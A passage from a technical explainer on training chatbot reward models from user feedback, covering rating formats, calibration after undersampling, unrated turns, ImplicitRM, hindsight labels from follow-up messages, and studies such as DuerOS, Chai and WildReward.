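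A split by date tests whether the reward model still works once the topics and the chatbot have changed. Han and colleagues tested on 5,000 conversations that all took place after the last training example. Nie and colleagues trained a preference model on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024. It picked the preferred reply in 72.5% of held-out comparisons from the September batch but only 57.2% from October's, where guessing would get 50%. Adding October's training data raised the October figure to 72.1%. Thumbs ratings probably become outdated in a similar way. The safest test uses ratings from new users in a later period.

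### What a pair provides and a single rating does not

The topic and the user's mood cancel out in a pair but not between single ratings. Splitting the score into two parts shows what this does to training:

$$r(x,y)=m(x)+d(x,y).$$

Here $m$ depends only on the context, and $d$ is how good the reply is compared with other replies to the same message. The Bradley-Terry loss trains only $d$, whereas cross-entropy on single ratings has to fit $m + d$. If a user gives a recipe a thumbs-down, the recipe may be bad or the user may have already been annoyed, and the data contain no second reply to the same person to show which.

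Nie and colleagues saw this in their thumbs-up models, which relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to an answer but not to the earlier clarifying question that had made it possible, so the models favored wordy answers over questions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the more general problem as confounding by user-specific factors. For example, if programmers were strict raters, a reward model could learn to give low scores to replies containing code.

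Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single rated replies instead of pairs. They took a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had chosen between two replies, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 otherwise. A reward model trained on these single replies with cross-entropy was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

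That is encouraging, but the test was easier than training on real ratings. Keeping a random half of each pair makes replies on every topic equally likely to be 1s and 0s, so $m$ can't predict the label and the model has no shortcut to learn. Real ratings may not be balanced this way, so the 3% is better read as the effect of the format alone. *WildReward* (2026) used messier data, training reward models directly on people's feedback in real conversations, without preference pairs. These models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, did better on reward-model benchmarks than models with 70 billion.

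### Correcting scores when ratings are rare

Meta AI received one heart per thousand messages, so a million randomly chosen messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts. Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples with 100,000 hearts, raising the share of positives from 0.1% to 10%. To get 100,000 hearts from randomly chosen messages, they would have had to train on 100 million messages.

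A model trained this way learns frequencies from data in which hearts are 100 times too common, so its scores are far too high. The correction follows from counting. Take $N$ similar replies, and let $p$ be the fraction that really get a heart. The developer keeps all $pN$ replies with hearts but only a fraction $\pi_0$ of the other $(1-p)N$. The share of hearts in the training data, which the raw score $\gamma$ estimates, is then

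$$\gamma=\frac{pN}{pN+\pi_0(1-p)N}.$$

$N$ cancels. Dividing $\gamma$ by $1-\gamma$ turns it into odds, and the relationship becomes simple:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\pi_0\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{\pi_0\gamma}{1-\gamma+\pi_0\gamma}.$$

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, set out this formula, which goes back to earlier work. (Copying the hearts instead of dropping other replies leads to the same result, because only the ratio of the two sampling rates matters.)

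In Meta's figures, the real odds of a heart are $0.001/0.999=1/999$, and the odds in the training data are $0.1/0.9=1/9$, so $\pi_0=9/999=1/111$. A raw score of 0.5 means odds of 1. Multiplying by $\pi_0$ gives odds of 1/111, or a probability of $1/112\approx0.9\%$.

| Raw score | Real probability of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

So a reply that scores 0.5 is very unlikely to get a heart, although it is about nine times as likely to get one as the average reply. A reply must score above 0.991 to be more likely than not to get a heart. The developer can make the correction in one line of code by subtracting $\log 111\approx4.71$ from $u$, which is already the logarithm of the odds, before applying $\sigma$.

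The formula is exact only if the model fits its training data perfectly. Phelps and colleagues point out that it makes no allowance for the model's own errors. If the model is overconfident, for instance, subtracting a constant won't fix that. An alternative is to collect a fresh sample with hearts at their natural rate and fit

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Setting $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_0=-4.71$ reproduces the counting formula, while a $\beta_1$ below 1 makes an overconfident model's predictions less extreme. Platt scaling, the traditional version of this method, uses $\gamma$ itself on the right-hand side instead of its log-odds. Phelps and colleagues prove that Platt scaling can't properly correct even a perfect model after this kind of sampling. They recommend a smooth curve where a straight line fits badly. Either fit needs a large fresh sample,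 since 100,000 messages would contain only about 100 hearts.

Evidence on how well such repairs work comes from outside language modelling. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested tree-based classifiers on five public datasets. Discarding common-class examples until the two classes were equal raised the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.052 to 0.186. Liu tried refitting the scores on held-out data in one case, after rebalancing with SMOTE, a method that invents extra rare-class examples. Refitting reduced the gap from 0.061 to 0.021. However, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, cites simulations in which refitting could not always undo the damage, and none of the 71 empirical studies it covers had measured the problem.

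Rebalancing may not even improve the classifier. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that rebalancing didn't help logistic regression rank cases better, and that moving the cut-off gave a similar trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. The good reason to rebalance a reward model's data is to avoid the expense of running a large network over 100 million mostly unrated messages.

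### When the correction doesn't matter

The correction subtracts the same number from every $u$, so it never changes which of two replies scores higher. A developer who generates several replies and keeps the best can therefore use raw scores. Raw scores also work with a cut-off that the developer chose by comparing them with human verdicts. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, and it doesn't depend on the proportion of positive and negative examples. Partly for this reason, Han and colleagues reported AUROC, which was 0.85.

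The correction does matter when someone uses the number itself, for example by reading 0.5 as "more likely than not", adding the score to other rewards, or averaging scores across replies. Suppose chatbot A writes two replies with raw scores of 0.5 each, and chatbot B writes two with scores of 0.1 and 0.85. A has the higher raw average, 0.5 against 0.475. After correction, the expected share of replies that get hearts is 0.9% for A and 2.5% for B, so B ranks higher.

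### Three treatments of unrated turns

The simplest way to handle unrated turns is to leave them out, as Xu and colleagues did. Every remaining label is then a real user rating, but the reward model learns only from replies that users chose to rate. Combining BlenderBot 3's rating rates with the crowdworkers' judgments suggests that users rated about 7% of the bad replies and under 4% of the good ones. Bad replies are therefore overrepresented in the training data, and the reward model scores ordinary replies too low. Shifting the scores by a constant would fix this only if the chance of a rating depended only on whether the reply was good or bad.

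Another treatment is to count every unrated turn as a 0, as Han and colleagues did. The training set is then as large as the developer likes and resembles real traffic, apart from any rebalancing. But the score now estimates a product:

$$P(\text{heart})=P(\text{good})\times P(\text{heart}\mid\text{good}),$$

assuming that nobody puts a heart on a bad reply. Suppose that 90% of replies about taxes are good and one satisfied user in 1,000 leaves a heart, while 60% of companionship replies are good and one satisfied user in 100 does. The tax replies get a score of 0.09% and the companionship replies 0.6%, even though the tax replies are better. This is fine for a developer who wants to predict hearts. It is a poor way to label replies as good or bad, because good replies in quiet parts of the product will look worse than mediocre ones elsewhere.

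The most ambitious approach is to model which turns get rated. With both a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, the developer can see whether each turn got a rating and train a second classifier to predict this. The developer then weights each rated turn by one divided by its predicted chance of being rated. If users rate 2% of companionship replies and 0.5% of recipes, a rated companionship reply counts 50 times and a rated recipe 200 times, which restores the proportions of real traffic. These weights correct for anything visible in the conversation, such as the topic, but not for private annoyance that made a user more likely to click. Very small predicted chances also cause problems, because a handful of ratings with enormous weights can dominate the training.

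### ImplicitRM

Training is harder when a product has only a positive button, such as a heart, because no reply has a definite bad label. A user who doesn't click may have disliked the reply or may just not click on things. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called ImplicitRM for this case. Its running example is copying a reply, which people do with facts they need for a document but rarely with small talk, even when they enjoy it.

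ImplicitRM assumes that a click happens only if the user liked the reply and was also inclined to act. That puts every reply in one of four groups:

| Group | Did the user like the reply? | Was the user inclined to click? | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-active | Yes | Yes | A click |
| Negative-active | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Positive-passive | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Negative-passive | No | No | Nothing |

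Two small networks sit on top of a frozen language model. One estimates $a$, the chance that the user likes the reply, and will serve as the reward model. The other estimates $t$, the chance that the user is inclined to click. Training repeats a short cycle of steps.

1. Compute $a$ and $t$ for each reply in the batch.
2. Use them to estimate which group each reply belongs to. A click settles the matter. For a silent reply, the chance that the user liked it anyway is the positive-passive share of all silent cases:

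$$w=\frac{a(1-t)}{1-at}.$$

3. Train the first network with cross-entropy, using $w$ as the label for silent replies and 1 for clicked ones:

$$-\big[w\log a+(1-w)\log(1-a)\big].$$

4. Train the second network in the same way. Its label for a silent reply is the chance that the user was inclined to click but disliked the reply, $(1-a)t/(1-at)$.

During the updates, the labels stay fixed, so that the networks can't lower the loss by shifting their own targets. (Wang and colleagues also add a tiny constant to the fractions for stability.)

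A reply with $a=0.8$ might get no click. If people rarely click in such conversations, say $t=0.1$, then $w=0.78$ and the missing click is only weak evidence against the reply. If nearly everyone clicks on replies they like, say $t=0.9$, then $w=0.29$ and the reply is probably bad. Counting unrated turns as negatives would set the label to 0 in both cases.

Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would get from knowing what every user thought. In the example, with $a=0.8$ and $t=0.1$, 8% of such replies get a click and a label of 1, and the other 92% get a label of 0.783. The average label is $0.08+0.92\times0.783=0.8$, which is the true share of users who liked the reply.

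The proof doesn't show how training will find the right values of $a$ and $t$, though. The log records only how often people click, which is the product $at$, so a click rate of 8% fits $a=0.8$ and $t=0.1$ just as well as $a=0.1$ and $t=0.8$. Training has to rely on something else to tell these apart, such as the features of the underlying language model. In the main experiments that model was itself a reward model, which presumably helps a good deal, although ImplicitRM also beat the naive method when built on general-purpose Qwen3 and Llama 2 models.

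For their experiments, Wang and colleagues took three public datasets with known quality labels and deleted most of the information to simulate clicks. The table gives each reward model's $R^2$ on the true labels.

| Dataset | Unrated counted as negative | Best of the other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

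Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating silence as a negative rating, a change that several older methods also make. ImplicitRM scores a few hundredths higher than the best of these. Removing either of its two ingredients lowered $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF, to 0.68 without the positive-passive group and to 0.65 when $t$ could not adapt. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for safety. On HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, it scored 0.93 with ImplicitRM and 0.84 with the naive reward model.

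The simulated users were simpler than real ones. Their chance of clicking depended on whether the reply was good and not on its topic, so the experiments didn't reproduce the contrast between facts and small talk that motivated the method. They also clicked more often than real users do. At the lowest rate tested, 10% of good replies got a click, while hearts on Meta AI are about 100 times rarer. The naive method fell furthest behind at that lowest rate, by about 0.65 on UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM also treats every click as sincere, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, but crowdworkers judged a tenth of BlenderBot 3's liked replies bad.

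### User ratings compared with crowdworker labels

To test how well user ratings work for training a reward model, Xu and colleagues trained the same 400-million-parameter network on several mixtures of data from the BlenderBot 3 deployment. Crowdworkers labeled both the users' messages and the chatbot's replies.

| Training data | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 94,428 user ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
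| User ratings after filtering raters | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| 22,928 crowdworker labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworker labels and filtered ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworker labels, ratings and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

(The dataset sizes are from before the split, so training used 84% of each.)

Training on free user ratings worked fairly well, but training on a quarter as many crowdworker labels worked much better, and adding the ratings to those labels gained only 0.4 points. Other runs varied the number of labels. On the validation data, the smallest set, 1,931 crowdworker labels, scored 82.5% alone, which was higher than the score from about 80,000 user ratings. Combining the two raised the score to 83.8%. With 7,724 labels, adding the ratings no longer helped. Each label required judgements from three people, so even the smallest set took nearly 6,000 paid judgements, which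 is a modest expense for a company.

However, this comparison put the ratings at a disadvantage. Crowdworkers supplied the test labels, so a model trained on crowdworker labels was learning the preferences of the same group that labeled the test. A user who disliked a sound recipe because it wasn't vegan counts as wrong here. The comparison measures how well each kind of data predicts crowdworkers' judgments. Testing against the later ratings of other users might well narrow the gap.

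The test was also easy because it included only turns on which all three annotators agreed. A deployed reward model will also have to label the harder cases that this excluded. Nie and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of filtering on pairs of replies. Their reward models matched the choice of a single randomly chosen annotator on 59% to 62% of pairs, but matched unanimous verdicts 71% to 73% of the time. The accuracies for BlenderBot 3x would presumably also be lower on an ordinary sample of turns.

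Still, there is a good argument for testing on unanimous cases. Before training on the new comparisons, Nie and colleagues' pointwise model scored 59.0% against single annotators and 66.8% against unanimous ones. Training raised the unanimous figure by about four points but barely changed the single-annotator figure, so the noisier single-annotator test alone would have missed most of the improvement. Reporting both figures avoids this problem.

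The reward model needs separate data to judge safety. Adding user ratings to the crowdworker labels lowered its accuracy on safe and unsafe turns from 90.4% to 87.6%, perhaps because users marked only about one reply in a thousand as inappropriate. Adding publicly available safety datasets raised it to 98.2% but lowered accuracy on ordinary good and bad turns by 1.7 points. Xu and colleagues still used this mixture to train their default reward model.

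Clean labels matter more for testing than for training. When Nie and colleagues trained the pointwise model on one random annotator's label per pair, it scored 71.0% on the unanimous test, compared with 70.9% when they trained it only on unanimous pairs. They caution that tasks with factually correct answers may need stricter labels. But for judgements of taste, a developer with a small budget should probably pay for three labels on each test turn and only one on each training turn.

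## Using the user's next message to judge a turn

Suppose a user asks about tomato seedlings and the chatbot replies about pizza. If the user then writes "What are you talking about?", a reader can tell that the reply was bad without knowing anything about seedlings. Chat logs contain a lot of this evidence because users respond to most of the chatbot's replies. Hancock and colleagues designed the self-feeding chatbot to use it, reasoning that it is easier to recognise a mistake afterwards than to avoid making it.

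### Logged turns and new replies

A model that reads the context $x$, the reply $y$ and the user's next message $o$ estimates $P(\text{good}\mid x,y,o)$, which serves as a hindsight label. Only logged turns can get this label. If the dialogue model drafts five answers, the user will react to at most one. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) faces this problem when training an assistant to predict how users will respond to its drafts. It uses the user's actual message for the draft the user saw, but has to use a simulated user's responses for the discarded ones.

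Reranking, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning all need scores for new replies. Developers can get them by training a second model, which sees only $x$ and $y$, to predict the hindsight labels. The two kinds of score are related by

$$P(\text{good}\mid x,y)=\sum_o P(o\mid x,y)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y,o).$$

The developer doesn't need to compute this sum, because the second model's score, as with ratings, tends towards the average label of similar replies, and the log already contains the different reactions in their natural proportions. Suppose 60% of users complain after an off-topic reply, which gives a hindsight label of 0.05, and 40% carry on politely, which gives 0.7. The second model will learn to score such replies at about $0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.7=0.31$. It will also reproduce any systematic errors in the labels.

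The last reply in a conversation has no next message to judge it by. The user may have left because the reply put them off or because it fully answered their question.

### Classifiers that read the next message

To train the self-feeding chatbot's classifier, Hancock and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with the bot and rate each reply from 1 to 5. A 1 counted as dissatisfied and a 3, 4 or 5 as satisfied. They discarded the 2s, which made the classes easier to separate. The classifier took the bot's last message and the user's response to it as input.

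The classifier's F1 score for spotting dissatisfaction was 0.84 with only 1,000 training examples and 0.90 with 40,000. F1 combines the share of flagged turns that are bad with the share of bad turns that get flagged. A hand-written list of typical complaints was right about 91% of the turns it flagged, but it missed 73% of the bad ones, for an F1 of 0.42. Flagging the turns where the chatbot was least certain what to say scored 0.56, about the same as flagging every turn.

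Shi and colleagues tested JUICER's satisfaction classifier with and without the user's next message. The table gives its balanced accuracy on crowdsourced conversations and on 923 crowdworker-checked replies from the BlenderBot 3 deployment.

| What the classifier reads | Crowdsourced conversations | Real deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Context and reply | 74.5% | 56.6% |
| Context, reply and next message | 95.8% | 59.7% |

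Adding the next message improved the classifier by 21 points on the crowdsourced data and 3 on the real data. The gap is mainly because crowdworkers who disliked a reply had to explain in their next message what was wrong with it, while those who liked it carried on chatting. The classifier therefore only had to tell complaints from small talk. Visitors to the BlenderBot 3 site had no such instructions, and many people who get a bad reply change the subject or leave.

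The classifier had also never trained on deployment conversations. Missing complaints can't have hurt the version without the next message, yet it still lost 18 points. The version with the next message lost 36, so perhaps half of that drop comes from the change of setting and half from the missing complaints. The 3-point gain is also uncertain. If about a sixth of the 923 replies were bad, each deployment figure has a standard error of around 2 points. Balanced F1 rose by more, from 64.8 to 71.2. A classifier trained on real follow-ups might do better, but 95% is unrealistic for a public chatbot.

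Ordinary users rarely comment on a reply. For *WildReward*, researchers at Tsinghua University had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. It labeled 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers read a sample of the neutral messages and found that about 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

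Some dissatisfaction may still be visible in messages that don't complain. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) took people's own reports of dissatisfaction as ground truth and found that their next messages revealed this dissatisfaction "to some extent". A change in how the person wrote seemed to be a useful clue, so it may help to give the labeller some of the user's earlier messages too.

### Both stages in DuerOS

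DuerOS, Baidu's voice assistant, plays songs and looks up things like flights and the weather. It sometimes mishears a request, and then it's better to ask the user a question than to play the wrong song. *A Transformer-Based User Satisfaction Prediction for Proactive Interaction Mechanism in DuerOS* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) describes how Baidu taught it when to ask. The system has to predict satisfaction before the user hears the response, so it can't wait for a reaction.

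1. Expert annotators labelled 10,000 logged turns as satisfying or not.
2. Shen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 21 features of the turn and the one after it. These included the time between the user's requests, how similar the requests were, and whether the second contained words like "no" or "stop". A quick repetition in slightly different words suggests that the first response was wrong.
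3. The logistic regression labelled between 5 and 32 million turns in each of three datasets.
4. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, learned to predict those labels from the current turn and the four before it, without seeing what came next.
5. In the live product, the transformer scores each prepared response. If the score is too low, DuerOS asks a clarifying question instead.

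The hindsight labels matched the experts' judgements on 83% to 85% of test turns. On the first dataset, the transformer matched the experts' judgements on about 72%, so not seeing the next turn lowered agreement by roughly 11 points.

The transformer's AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.96 when measured against hindsight labels, but between 0.75 and 0.81 when measured against the experts' labels. It had become very good at imitating the logistic regression, including its mistakes. A developer who tests a reward model only on hindsight labels will therefore overestimate its performance, and even 1,000 expert labels are enough to reveal the problem.

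Shen and colleagues then ran a two-week test with live users. Experts rated satisfaction on 1,000 sampled requests from each group, taking into account whether a clarifying question had been worth the interruption. The average was 0.654 without a predictor and 0.684 with the transformer. If most ratings were 0 or 1, the standard error of the difference is about 0.02, so the improvement is plausible but not firmly established. DuerOS used the predictor's score only to decide when to ask a clarifying question, so the test doesn't show how well the labels would work for fine-tuning.

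### Labels from behaviour alone

The first stage can use simple rules about what the user did next, instead of a trained classifier or human labels. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, labelled 3.1 million BlenderBot 3 replies this way. Under one rule, a reply counted as good if the user answered at all, and under another, if the answer had at least 20 words. Other rules required an answer of at least five words that existing classifiers labelled as positive or joyful.

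Pang and colleagues trained a model for each rule to predict the label from the conversation and the reply. On test sets with equal numbers of good and bad labels, the models were right 60% to 76% of the time, except those for rules that counted all of the user's later messages or words. Those models were right less than 60% of the time, and the researchers dropped those rules. They then had BlenderBot draft 20 replies to each message and kept the one with the highest score.

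Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with the ordinary chatbot's. They made 200 comparisons for most rules, but 100 each for the rules that required just an answer or just five words. The remaining comparisons in the second column were ties. A language model checked 200 replies per rule for various kinds of behaviour.

| A reply counts as good if the user's next message | Crowdworkers preferred ordinary / selected reply | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
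|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ordinary chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| exists | 33% / 32% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| has at least 20 words | 31% / 43% | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| has at least 5 words | 31% / 36% | 19% | 9.5% | 56% |
| has at least 5 words and isn't negative | 29% / 37.5% | 13% | 6% | 60% |
| has at least 5 words and is positive | 31.5% / 38% | 9.5% | 6% | 41% |
| has at least 5 words and is joyful | 27% / 36.5% | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

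Selecting for any answer at all didn't make the replies better, and it produced the highest share of controversial replies, perhaps because provoking people is a good way to get a response. Ordinary replies already averaged 0.957 on this score, so it also left little room for choosing between drafts. The 20-word rule won the most comparisons and left the share of controversial replies unchanged. The share of unfriendly replies rose from 9% to 12.5%, but that is only 7 more replies out of 200 and could easily be chance. The joy rule halved the share of controversial replies, which is much less likely to be chance.

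Every rule made the chatbot ask more questions, which keeps people talking whether or not they want the questions. Pang and colleagues also point out that avoiding controversy can mean avoiding serious subjects. A user who is upset about an injustice won't sound joyful even after an excellent reply.

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, tested behavioural labels on a larger scale. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, call them pseudo-labels. They used three kinds:

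- **Continuation:** the reply is good if the user sends at least a set number of further messages.
- **Retry:** the reply is bad if the user presses a button to generate a different one.
- **Stars:** the reply is good if its star rating, out of four, reaches a chosen level.

The reward models were versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For each message, a 6-billion-parameter chatbot drafted four replies and the app displayed the one with the highest score. In a 30-day experiment, separate groups of new users got the chatbot with different reward models or with none. The table shows changes relative to the group with no reward model. Retention is the share of users still using the app on day 30.

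| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures each have an uncertainty of about 4.5 points. Training the reward model to predict retries barely lengthened conversations, but it improved retention twice as much as training it to predict continuation. Conversation length was therefore a poor guide even to retention, the company's commercial goal. A retry is a more specific complaint than stopping, because a user who asks for another reply probably disliked the first, while one who stops writing may just be busy.

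Star ratings helped less in a separate test. Predicting three or more stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, and predicting four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the top rating did little to distinguish better replies from worse ones. But the test measured conversation length, which favours continuation labels by design.

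More data helped more than a larger reward model. Ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with 5 points for ten times as many parameters. Behavioural labels suit large datasets because every reply gets one. However, nobody in these experiments judged whether the replies were better, and people can return to a companion app for reasons that aren't good for them.

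### Predicting the reaction to a new reply

A language model can also supply the missing reaction itself. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, wrote lists of things that a pleased or displeased user might say, such as "That makes perfect sense!" and "You didn't adhere to my instructions." They then calculated how likely a language model thought each remark was after a given reply. With $F^+$ for the positive remarks and $F^-$ for the negative ones, the score is

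$$\frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f\in F^+}\log p(f\mid x,y)\;-\;\frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f\in F^-}\log p(f\mid x,y).$$

If the positive remarks have an average log-probability of −12 and the negative ones −15, the reply scores 3. Each of three qualities (understanding, engagingness and following instructions) had ten positive and ten negative remarks, and the final score averages the three results. Unlike a hindsight labeller, this method can rank new drafts, because it doesn't need the user's actual next message.

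Using Llama 3 8B Instruct without further training, the method picked the reply that people preferred in 66.4% of pairs, averaged over eight datasets. Ranking replies by how likely the model was to write them was right in 56.3% of pairs. Dropping either list cut the method's accuracy to between 55% and 58%, probably because some conversations make any comment on the reply more likely, an effect that the subtraction cancels out.

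Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the scoring model on 100,000 pieces of written feedback, which GPT-3.5 had reworded to sound like it came from users. Accuracy rose to 71.0%. ArmoRM, a reward model trained on about a million annotated comparisons, averaged 76.3%, excluding one dataset it had trained on.

Llama 3 then wrote several replies to each of 100,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each prompt formed a training pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the better reply in each pair, raised Llama 3's win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 28.7% to 33.2% using the scorer without fine-tuning, and to 34.2% using the fine-tuned scorer. For Qwen2 7B, the scorer without fine-tuning lowered the win rate slightly, from 29.7% to 28.8%, while the fine-tuned one raised it to 34.3%.

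No real user reacts in this method, so the score reflects a language model's idea of a typical user. A product with unusual users would need a model of those users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) takes a step toward this by training simulated users on real conversation logs. At each turn, the simulators produce a private reaction, a numerical rating and the next message. As rewards for reinforcement learning, these ratings worked as well as scores from a separate judge model and took less than half the computing.

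### WildReward and learning from real follow-ups

*WildReward* uses the same two stages as DuerOS, with a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the hindsight labeller. The model sorted follow-up messages in WildChat into explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Its instructions were to choose neutral unless the evidence for another label was strong.

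The researchers then relabelled a neutral follow-up as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one on a similar subject, which added about 12,300 examples. They also corrected 572 labels where users had complained after the chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. Dropping the remaining neutral cases left 186,000 labelled replies.

The reward model, built on Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters, sees the conversation and the reply but not the follow-up. Its labels are grades $g$ from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). For $k=1,2,3$, it estimates the probability $P_k$ that the grade is above $k$, and training minimises

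$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\big[\mathbf 1(g>k)\log P_k+\mathbf 1(g\le k)\log(1-P_k)\big].$$

This is the usual binary loss applied to three yes-or-no questions. It uses the order of the grades without assuming they are evenly spaced. The final score is $1+P_1+P_2+P_3$, the expected grade. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give 2.6.

The 8-billion-parameter version had mixed results against two older reward models with 70 billion parameters. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse reply often has the more attractive style, it scored 69.7%, while the better of the two larger models scored 54.0%. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0%, while the larger models scored 94% to 95%. Using examples from ten times as many users, with the same amount of data, produced a better reward model.

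The 572 corrected refusals made up only 0.3% of the data but had a large effect. With them, the 4-billion-parameter version preferred a proper refusal of a harmful request in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5% without them. But it also favored refusals too often on harmless requests, where its preference for a helpful answer over a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

The researchers also used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. During training, Llama wrote eight replies to each prompt, and DPO used the best and worst as a pair. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM chose the pairs. The average reached only 58.6 when all the pairs were chosen before training began, so most of the benefit depended on scoring new replies as Llama changed.

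Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use real follow-ups without labels or a reward model. They show the dialogue model the user's next message as a hint about how it should have answered, then recalculate the probability of each token in the original reply. The training signal for token $i$ is

$$A_i=\log\frac{p(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

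In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and objects. Given the objection, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so their $A_i$ is negative and training makes them rarer. This method scores each part of the reply separately, whereas a thumbs-down would penalise the "yes" as well.

One study trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3 8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Qwen3 4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 1 point on difficult maths and coding prompts. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reported less consistent results from training on what users asked for in their follow-ups. Performance improved on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones.

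## Labelling the turns nobody rated

BlenderBot 3's log contained about 2.6 million unrated replies. Scoring them is simple because the developer only has to run the trained reward model once on each reply and store the result. Deciding which scores are reliable enough to use as labels is harder.

### Making scores comparable

A cut-off only works if a score means the same thing in every conversation, and training a preference model on pairs doesn't guarantee this. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which learns a separate reward model for each user, addresses the problem by penalising the square of each pair's average score to pull the averages towards zero.

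On two datasets, training on predicted labels without the penalty lowered accuracy by 3 to 6.5 points for users the model had trained on. With the penalty, predicted labels raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

The developer then needs to turn scores into probabilities. PerSPL sorts the human-labelled replies by score and fits a step function that never decreases to estimate how often replies with a given score are preferred. It uses only human labels for this fit, because the model's predicted labels would just agree with its own scores.

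### A worked example

In an illustrative example with numbers similar to BlenderBot 3's, 830 of 1,000 unrated replies are good and 170 are bad, and the reward model labels 88% of each class correctly. It marks about 150 of the bad replies as bad, but also 12% of the good ones, or almost 100 replies. Only 60% of the roughly 249 replies marked bad are actually bad, while 97% of the 751 marked good are good.

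The two labels differ so much in reliability because there are nearly five good replies for every bad one. If a share $b$ of all replies are bad, and the model flags a fraction $c$ of the bad ones and $f$ of the good ones, the share of flagged replies that are bad is

$$\frac{bc}{bc+(1-b)f}.$$

A stricter cut-off for "bad" lowers both $c$ and $f$, but usually lowers $f$ by a larger factor. For a numerical example, suppose the model's raw outputs form two bell curves of equal width, one for good replies and one for bad, and the developer has converted those outputs into accurate probabilities that a reply is good.

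| Rule | Marked bad | Share of these that are bad | Marked good | Share of these that are good | Left unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad below 0.83, otherwise good | 249 | 60% | 751 | 97% | 0 |
| Bad below 0.5, otherwise good | 144 | 81% | 856 | 94% | 0 |
| Bad below 0.2, good above 0.8 | 85 | 93% | 767 | 97% | 148 |
| Bad below 0.1, good above 0.9 | 59 | 96% | 693 | 98% | 248 |

The first row is the original example, where the model marks a reply bad even if it has an 80% chance of being good. A developer can easily set such a cutoff by accident. If a reward model was trained on equal numbers of good and bad replies, a raw score of 0.5 corresponds to an 83% chance of being good in this log. BlenderBot 3's users gave about as many likes as dislikes, so a cutoff of 0.5 on the raw scores would have come close to the first row.

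Being stricter means finding fewer of the bad replies. The third rule catches 79 of the 170, compared with 150 for the first.

### Why negative targets need more caution

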